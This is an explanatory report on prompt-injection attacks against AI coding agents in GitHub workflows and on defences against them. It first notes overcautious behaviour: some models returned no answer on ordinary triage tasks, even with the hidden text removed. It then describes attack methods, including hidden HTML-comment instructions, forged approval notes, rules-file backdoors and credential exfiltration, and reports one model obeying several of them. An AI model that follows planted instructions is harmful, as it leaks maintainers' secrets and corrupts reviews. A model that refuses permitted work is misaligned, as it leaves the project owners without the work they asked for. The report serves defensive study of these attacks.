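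Suppose Ruth has one agent review pull requests and leave a hidden note saying "approved", and a second agent merge any pull request that has this note. Tomas can find the note in the source of an earlier pull request and post a copy under his own. If the second agent checks only for the note, it will merge his change without a review. To detect the forgery, it would have to check who wrote the note.

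Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, declare a change ready to merge or record that an agent bypassed a check. These would be the most useful to forge. In 986 of the 1,519 coordination posts, a language model reads the note as an instruction, while in the other 533 a script searches for it. A script that doesn't check who wrote the note can also accept a forged one.

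This risk remains theoretical. The researchers didn't examine whether the agents and scripts check who wrote a note, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. The fake note in Microsoft's agent-framework repository came closest, but its author had invented the format. That note shows that attackers have thought of posing as a project's internal systems, and copying an existing marker would take less effort than inventing one.

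### Replaying the attacks against five models

To estimate whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models, along with a short prompt describing the targeted agent's job. The models could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. These tools were imitations, so they recorded what each model tried to do without carrying it out.

The researchers ran every attack twice, once with the original source and once without the HTML comments, for 430 runs in total. They counted an attack as successful only if the model took the harmful action in the first run and not in the second. Without the second run, they might have attributed actions to the hidden text that the model would have taken anyway, such as listing the files in a folder.

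| Model | Obeyed | Returned no answer | Pointed out the planted text | Returned no answer without the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed seven attacks fully and one partly. It tried to contact the attacker's server after reading one of the Codex issues and to print its environment after reading the other. It applied the labels the attacker wanted in four cases. It followed four of the eight attacks that forged a verdict, four of the 19 that aimed to steal secrets, and none of the 16 side jobs.

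The overall rate of 19 per cent understates the danger to triage agents. Luna failed in 7 of the 17 attacks on these agents (41 per cent) and in only one other attack. Maintainers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the model most likely to follow an attacker's instructions may also be a common choice for triage.

The stronger models resisted the attacks but sometimes did not complete the task. Opus returned no answer in about half of its runs, and it failed to answer six times even after the researchers removed the hidden text. An outsider might be able to stop such an agent from labelling an issue by including something that makes it refuse. Haiku and Sonnet more often completed the task and warned about the planted text.

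None of this proves that the four resistant models are immune. By the Wilson interval, no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, or 10 per cent if the eleven nearly identical bait issues count as one attempt. The experiment also simplified reality in several ways:

- Each model gave only one response per version, so the researchers could judge an attack with several stages only by its first step. This may explain why none of the side jobs worked.
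- The prompts only approximated the instructions that the real projects use. A real workflow may have extra defences or extra weaknesses.
- The projects may have been running older or smaller models when the attackers posted the text.

Evidence from live workflows is scarcer and more mixed. The Hacker News' *Claude Code and Gemini CLI Flaws* (2026) reports that an issue from an account with no privileges was enough to run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's own coding-agent repositories, but this doesn't show how often attackers succeed. Orca Security lists a prompt injection from the hackerbot-claw campaign, against a Claude-based workflow in ambient-code/platform, as "detected and blocked". The same campaign succeeded against other projects through ordinary weaknesses in their workflows.

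### Attacks the search could not find

Nakibly and Babo counted only text that GitHub hides from human readers. They would have missed an instruction in an issue's visible title, as in the Cline case, or in its visible text. Several of the best-known demonstrations, including GitLost and the one by Invariant Labs, used visible instructions.

The search also left out source code, commit messages and rules files. Rules files matter because several models that ignored a request in a pull request's description obeyed it in a rules file. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes a real-world attempt, in which one of the campaign's seven attacks modified a CLAUDE.md file that an AI reviewer used. The search could not cover private repositories either, and in posts it covered only HTML comments, so it would have missed invisible Unicode characters there. This last gap is probably small,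 since only one of the 107 READMEs with AI-directed text used such characters.

The rate of one in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum for prompt injection of all kinds. Nobody has made a comparable count of visible instructions, so the true rate is unknown. Such a count would be harder, because the researchers narrowed 142.7 million posts to a number they could read by looking for concealed instructions.

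Attackers can also use hidden text against a project without involving a model. In November 2026, rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* described a campaign discovered by Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work. Radware found commands hidden in HTML comments in 83 issues, pull requests and comments across 61 repositories. The attackers used ordinary code injection against CI jobs, the automated workflows that build and test a project's code.

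This campaign alone included almost twice as many posts as the 43 attacks on agents. Nakibly and Babo excluded 30 posts of this kind from their results, but that number can't be used to compare the two methods. Their models filtered for text addressed to an AI, so they would have discarded most shell commands before the manual review. The two sets may also overlap.

Attacks on a shell and attacks on an agent look alike as text, and both often aim at the same credentials. An attack on a shell works every time if the workflow has the flaw it exploits, but an attack on an agent also depends on the model.

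## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A stranger's post can damage Tidebook only if something starts an agent, the post reaches it, and the agent follows instructions in the post or in a file that came with it. The agent also needs access to something valuable, permission to act and, for a theft, a way to send data out. Ruth can interrupt an attack at any of these steps, but most defences also take away something that she or her contributors use.

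### Nine attacks and five ordinary tasks

Isbarov and colleagues measured both effects in GitInject's live workflows. They tested five defences separately and in two combinations. All nine attacks arrived by pull request. Four stole a credential, four made the reviewer overlook a security flaw, and one increased the owner's bill with a very long description. In the five ordinary tasks, the agent had to find vulnerable code, notice missing tests, recognise a false alarm about a secret, check a security fix and spot outdated documentation.

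| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Checkout credentials not stored | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the large bill |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, the large bill |
| Markdown files removed before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks that used instructions in the description, the large bill |
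| Reviews only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the change |
| First three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One corrupted review, the large bill |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing |

The researchers chose attacks that already worked without a defence, so "2 of 9" describes which kinds of attack remain, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

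The first defence is a single setting that stops GitHub's checkout component from leaving a copy of the job's token on the machine for later Git commands. The reviewing agents evidently didn't need this copy, since they completed all five tasks without it, and three of the attempted thefts failed because there was nothing to steal. A workflow that later pushes changes would have to supply the token another way. The setting also doesn't protect the Gemini key, which the agent program holds.

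Taking away shell commands stopped all four thefts, but one ordinary task that needed a shell also failed. It didn't prevent corrupted reviews, because an agent can leave a flaw out of a review using only the tools it needs to read code and write reviews.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people outside the trusted list, whose pull requests the agent never reviewed. It didn't make the agent any harder to deceive. The loss of one task in five also understates the harm to a project like Tidebook, where no outsider's pull request would get an automated review.

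Forbidding the agent to merge changes keeps a deceived agent from accepting malicious code by itself. The restriction looks useless in the table partly because the researchers counted an attack as successful if it achieved its original aim, and neither publishing a token nor writing a misleading review requires a merge.

Isbarov and colleagues recommend that projects wanting automatic reviews of outsiders' work combine the first three defences. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each caused one task to fail, but the combination also caused only one failure, so the same task probably failed under both defences.

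### Who can start the agent

GitHub's Agentic Workflows can skip a run before the agent starts, based on the author's relationship to the project (GitHub's *Example*). Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, accepts tasks only from people with write access (Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*).

A check like this would have kept outsiders from starting Cline's triage agent. But Cline had installed that agent to answer outsiders' issues, so the check would have removed most of its purpose.

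Letting only members call an agent is less disruptive when the agent waits for a command. GitInject also tested a sample Cline workflow that started whenever anybody mentioned the agent in a comment, and got it to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. If only members could call the agent, outsiders could still open issues and members could still ask it for help with them.

However, a member might call the agent on a malicious issue, as happened in the Invariant Labs demonstration. The user started the agent, and the outsider only supplied the text.

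### Which posts reach the agent

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode to its MCP server. When a user turns it on, the server returns an error if the agent tries to read an issue or pull request in a public repository and the person who wrote it doesn't have push access to that repository. The server also leaves out comments and reviews by people without push access. Private repositories work as before.

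Lockdown mode is aimed at attacks like the Invariant Labs demonstration, in which the agent read an outsider's issue. Whether it would have stopped that exact sequence depends on how the tool that lists a repository's issues behaves, and the announcement doesn't name that tool. Lockdown mode wouldn't have stopped the 0DIN attack, which used a repository's own files.

Lockdown mode would also hide Tomas's report about Brest from Ruth's agent. GitHub lists issue triage, planning and spam detection among the jobs for which a project may turn the mode off, because these need to read everyone's posts. The mode is therefore hardest to use for the agents that are most exposed to strangers. According to GitHub's instructions, using the mode in Agentic Workflows also requires an additional token. Ruth would have to limit that token to Tidebook, because a token with wider access made GitLost possible.

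Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026) describes a test by someone who was not a collaborator on the repository. The server hid an outsider's issue, as intended, but also hid one whose author probably had push access. The tester's token couldn't look up other people's permissions, so the server couldn't confirm that any author was trustworthy. Lockdown mode therefore suits maintainers better than people whose agents read other projects.

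The mode has also had security flaws. Aikido lists faulty permission checks that could let outsiders' text through; GitHub fixed them in version 1.0.3. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) described another flaw affecting servers that several people shared over HTTP. The server kept the first user's credentials and used them to check permissions for everyone who connected later.

The first user might see a repository differently from the second, so the server could misclassify an author and, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, pass an outsider's text to the model as trusted. If the first user's token expired, every later check failed until somebody restarted the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.0, and lists versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2 as affected. Users of those versions need to update, though anyone running a server alone wouldn't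 have had their checks confused with another user's.

Agentic Workflows have a more flexible filter. GitHub Next ranks content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it:

1. Merged changes rank highest.
2. Posts by owners, members and collaborators come next, along with everything in private repositories.
3. Contributors' posts rank below those.
4. Posts by people with no history on the project rank lower still.
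5. Posts by blocked users rank last.

The maintainer chooses the lowest rank of contributor whose text the agent may see. A separate program removes text from anyone ranked lower before it reaches the model, and GitHub says this program logs what it removes. Ruth could check the log for useful reports that were removed. But if she wants her agent to label a newcomer's first issue, she has to let newcomers' text through.

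### Should software remove hidden text?

Removing HTML comments stops attacks that depend on them. When Nakibly and Babo removed the comments from the 43 attacks they had found, none of the five models carried one out. But the experiment's design made this result almost certain, because they counted an action as obedience only if removing the comment prevented it.

The same filter would have deleted hidden text, including the notes that projects leave for their own agents, from 2,238 posts that weren't attacks, or about 52 for every attack. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text that outsiders write and keeping what the project's own members and bots write.

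In their data, the filter would probably have caught the 30 attacks that didn't come from repository owners' accounts. It would have missed the other 13, including the 11 bait issues aimed at volunteers' agents. A volunteer would need a filter that also treats the owner of an unfamiliar repository as an outsider.

Insiders can also be hard to identify. GitHub lists the people who wrote 299 of the 1,519 coordination posts only as contributors, partly because members of an organisation can keep their membership private. A filter that trusted only owners, members and collaborators would delete the notes in those posts, about a fifth of the total. Nakibly and Babo identified these people by checking the projects' histories, but a maintainer could instead keep a list of trusted accounts.

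Templates cause a similar problem, because a hidden notice from Ruth's template appears under Tomas's name in his pull request. The filter would have to recognise text from her template as well as text from her account.

Despite these complications, filtering by author is the better rule for a triage agent. Removing hidden instructions from outsiders' bug reports does little harm, because honest outsiders rarely need to include them. The rule also keeps the notes that the project's own agents use, and deleting those could do a lot of harm.

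Neither rule affects visible text, such as the issue in GitLost or the title in the Cline attack. Removing comments also leaves other places to hide text, so Trail of Bits could still hide its instructions from the maintainer.

The protection also varies by product. GitHub's MCP server has removed invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks by default since December 2025, and Microsoft says Copilot's cloud agent filters out HTML comments. But other Copilot products have followed hidden text:

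- In an attack called CamoLeak, Copilot Chat read a hidden comment in a pull request and could then leak private code, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft*.
- The Hacker News (2026) reported that hidden instructions in an issue could control Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment. Orca Security called this attack RoguePilot, and Microsoft patched it.

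The evidence on Copilot's own agent also conflicts. Trail of Bits found that hidden HTML comments were removed, but VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists one as the way into that agent in the Comment and Control attacks months later, in April 2026. The filter may have missed some routes, so maintainers shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Which files count as instructions

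The safest way to handle a rules file in an outsider's pull request is to keep it away from the reviewing agent. When Isbarov and colleagues removed Markdown files before the review, all six attacks that used a rules file failed. The same measure would have stopped the hackerbot-claw campaign's attempt to mislead a reviewer by changing CLAUDE.md.

If the agent can't see the documentation, it can't check whether a code change has made Tidebook's README wrong. Blocking every pull request that changes CLAUDE.md would keep less text from the agent, but would also reject useful corrections to the project's instructions.

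Removing Markdown files leaves other files that can instruct an agent. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's component for GitHub supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues haven't tested whether attackers can use these. A complete filter would exclude all such files from untrusted changes, but vendors keep adding new kinds, so a maintainer's list could be out of date after the next release.

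The defence also stops working once a maintainer merges the file, so it couldn't have protected users of a project that had already accepted the Rules File Backdoor. Agents can't ignore all merged rules files, because a project needs a way to tell them its conventions.

### What the agent can access

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. A program between the agent and its tools enforces the rule by comparing each call with earlier ones. Suppose Ruth's agent reads an issue in Tidebook and then tries to open her forecasting code:

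1. The first call names Ruth as the owner and Tidebook as the repository.
2. The second call names the same owner but a different repository.
3. The program blocks the second call, whatever reason the agent gives for it.

The rule would have stopped the agent in Invariant Labs' own demonstration from reading the private repositories. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the planted text, but it covers only the tools that its author lists. It also blocks legitimate work across repositories. To copy a function from the forecasting service into Tidebook, Ruth has to move it between two sessions herself.

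A narrower token can have a similar effect, but Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for many agents. Ruth's laptop agent may need the forecasting code on Monday and Tidebook on Tuesday. The session rule allows both, while a token for one repository would force her to switch credentials.

Some products include a version of this limit. Copilot's cloud agent can access only the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Agentic Workflows let a maintainer list the repositories an agent may read. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* suggests a template that allows only the current repository, which would have kept the agent in GitLost from reading the private README.

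It would have done little for Cline, where the attacker could reach the release credentials through a cache in the same repository.

Access limits therefore have to cover the machine and its secrets as well as repositories. Nakibly and Babo advise maintainers to keep project secrets and cloud credentials away from any job that an outsider's post can start. An agent still needs a key to contact its model, though.

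GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps the key for the model vendor's service in a separate container from the agent. The agent sends its requests to a program in that container, which adds the key and passes them to the vendor. A planted instruction to print the agent's environment, like those in Comment and Control, wouldn't reveal that key. The agent needs compilers and scripts to do programming work, so GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected folders. GitHub calls this a trade-off between security and usefulness, since an empty container would be safer but the agent could do much less in it.

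Limiting tools can also save money. GitHub's MCP server lets users load individual tools instead of whole groups, and GitHub found that loading three to ten common tools used about 60 to 90 per cent less of the model's context than loading the default groups. GitHub introduced this option mainly to reduce costs and improve responses, but if Ruth loaded only the tools for reading issues and files, it would also prevent her agent from publishing anything through that server.

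### What the agent can do without approval

Nakibly and Babo recommend giving agents a shell only when they need one. Without a shell, Cline's triage agent couldn't have installed the attacker's package. They also say that a model's verdict alone should never let a change through a security check. An outsider can try to forge such a verdict, as in the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework. They prefer to base the decision on a label or status that only maintainers can set.

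Vendors often use human approval where they don't isolate the agent. GitLab runs its automated agents on isolated machines with limited network access, and nobody approves their individual actions. Its chat and editor agents don't have this isolation, and users instead approve the agents' changes to GitLab and, in the editor, their terminal commands. GitLab says security in those products relies mainly on that approval unless the agent's tools are strictly limited.

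Approval has one advantage over a fixed rule, which is that the user knows what she asked for. If Ruth asks about Tidebook's issues and the agent requests permission to read her forecasting code, she can see that something is wrong. A program that checks only her token would allow the request.

An approval request protects a developer only if she reads it and it contains the information she needs to decide. Users who have chosen "Always Allow" don't see these requests. In the 0DIN attack, a developer could have approved a routine-looking set-up command without learning what it would download. In the Cursor attack on MCP configuration, the editor ran the command while the user was still deciding.

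Asking for approval less often, and later, may work better. GitLab suggests letting an agent read widely but write only on the computer of the user, who can then check the result before publishing it. Copilot's cloud agent puts its changes on a separate branch, and the person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request. Ruth would then read one finished change instead of approving twenty separate steps. This later review could stop private text from appearing in public, but it wouldn't undo a command that had already run.

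Even a careful final review fails if Ruth reads only what the agent wrote. In GitInject's corrupted reviews, nothing in the text showed that a warning was missing. She would have to examine the code herself, which is the work she wanted the agent to reduce. Isbarov and colleagues still recommend that people check AI-approved changes in projects that accept outsiders' pull requests.

### Where the agent's output can go

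Agentic Workflows hold back an agent's proposed posts until other programs check them. The maintainer chooses which kinds of post the agent may create and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. The programs can also remove web addresses.

Removing web addresses would have broken the main attack on GitLab Duo, which sent private code out in an image's address. It would presumably also remove useful links from honest comments. Limiting the number of comments prevents spam but not leaks, as GitLost needed only one comment to publish a private file.

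A firewall leaves a similar gap. It would block an agent from sending data to an unknown server, which is what the hidden instructions in a Codex issue called for. But GitHub says the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent always allows the addresses Copilot uses to reach GitHub, and the credentials stolen in Comment and Control were sent out through GitHub.

Secret scanning can catch some of what a firewall lets through. GitHub's MCP server applies it by default in public repositories (GitHub), but the user can bypass the block, so this check also depends partly on the user's attention.

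GitLab suggests dividing the work between two agents. One reads a merge request and prepares notes, and the other receives only those notes and posts the review, so the agent that reads the attacker's text can't publish anything. GitLab concedes that planted text may still spoil the notes and that the review may be worse.

Its diagram goes further and describes the planted instructions as blocked, which is too optimistic. In GitLab's example, the first agent can read files, so an attacker could try to make it copy private text into its notes. The second agent might then publish that text without seeing the original instructions. The design works best if the first agent also can't read anything private.

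### Scanning for attacks and weaknesses

Software can also look for planted instructions before an agent acts on them. GitLab sends text through a HiddenLayer detector, but on GitLab.com the detector only records suspicious text by default, and a group's owner has to turn on blocking. Invariant Labs reported that many ready-made detectors missed its planted issue, which was written in ordinary English. A detector that blocked more text would probably also block more honest posts, such as bug reports that quote an attack.

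GitHub's code scanning instead looks for weaknesses in a project's code. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes AI applications scanning, a feature that projects can turn on to look for risks such as indirect prompt injection in software that uses AI. It might have warned Cline's maintainers about their triage workflow when they added it, but it doesn't filter the issues that strangers post later.

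The other feature, AI Scan for pull requests, looks for ordinary security flaws in languages that GitHub's main scanner doesn't cover. It doesn't load CLAUDE.md or similar files as instructions, so the rules-file attacks from GitInject shouldn't work on it. But it skips pull requests from forks, which outsiders normally use to submit code, and its findings can't block a merge.

### Better models or limits outside them?

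Better models can resist attacks that limits on files and tools don't cover. A reviewing agent has to read and judge code from outsiders, and an attack on that judgement may not involve any forbidden action. In GitInject's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every instruction in a description or rules file without any of the defences in the table. The one attack that still corrupted a review under the three recommended defences worked only on GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models. Choosing a different model would have stopped it without blocking any outside contributors.

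A stronger model is only a partial defence, since Claude Opus 4.7 still ran up the large bill. A stronger model may also refuse legitimate work, as some models did in Nakibly and Babo's replay. An attacker can also keep testing new wordings on a copy of the workflow.

Limits enforced outside the model hold however the planted text is worded. If Ruth's agent can't read the forecasting code, no planted text can make it publish that code. The limits also stay in place when the vendor changes the model, which matters because newer models aren't always more resistant to these attacks.

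Limits can fail too. Lockdown mode had faulty permission checks, and GitLost succeeded because no check connected the private file to the public comment. But developers can find and fix a faulty check and test that it blocks every request of that kind, whereas they can't test a model on every possible wording.

Limiting an agent's access is the stronger defence against theft and unwanted changes, because the agent needs access to do that harm. Corrupted judgement is harder to contain, so a project has to rely on a resistant model and on people who check the code. Limits can contain most of the harm Ruth's labelling agent could do. If the agent has no shell and no access to private files, and a separate program lets it apply only existing labels to the issue that started it, she can use a small, cheap model. An attacker who deceives the agent could still mislabel that issue and waste some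 of her money.
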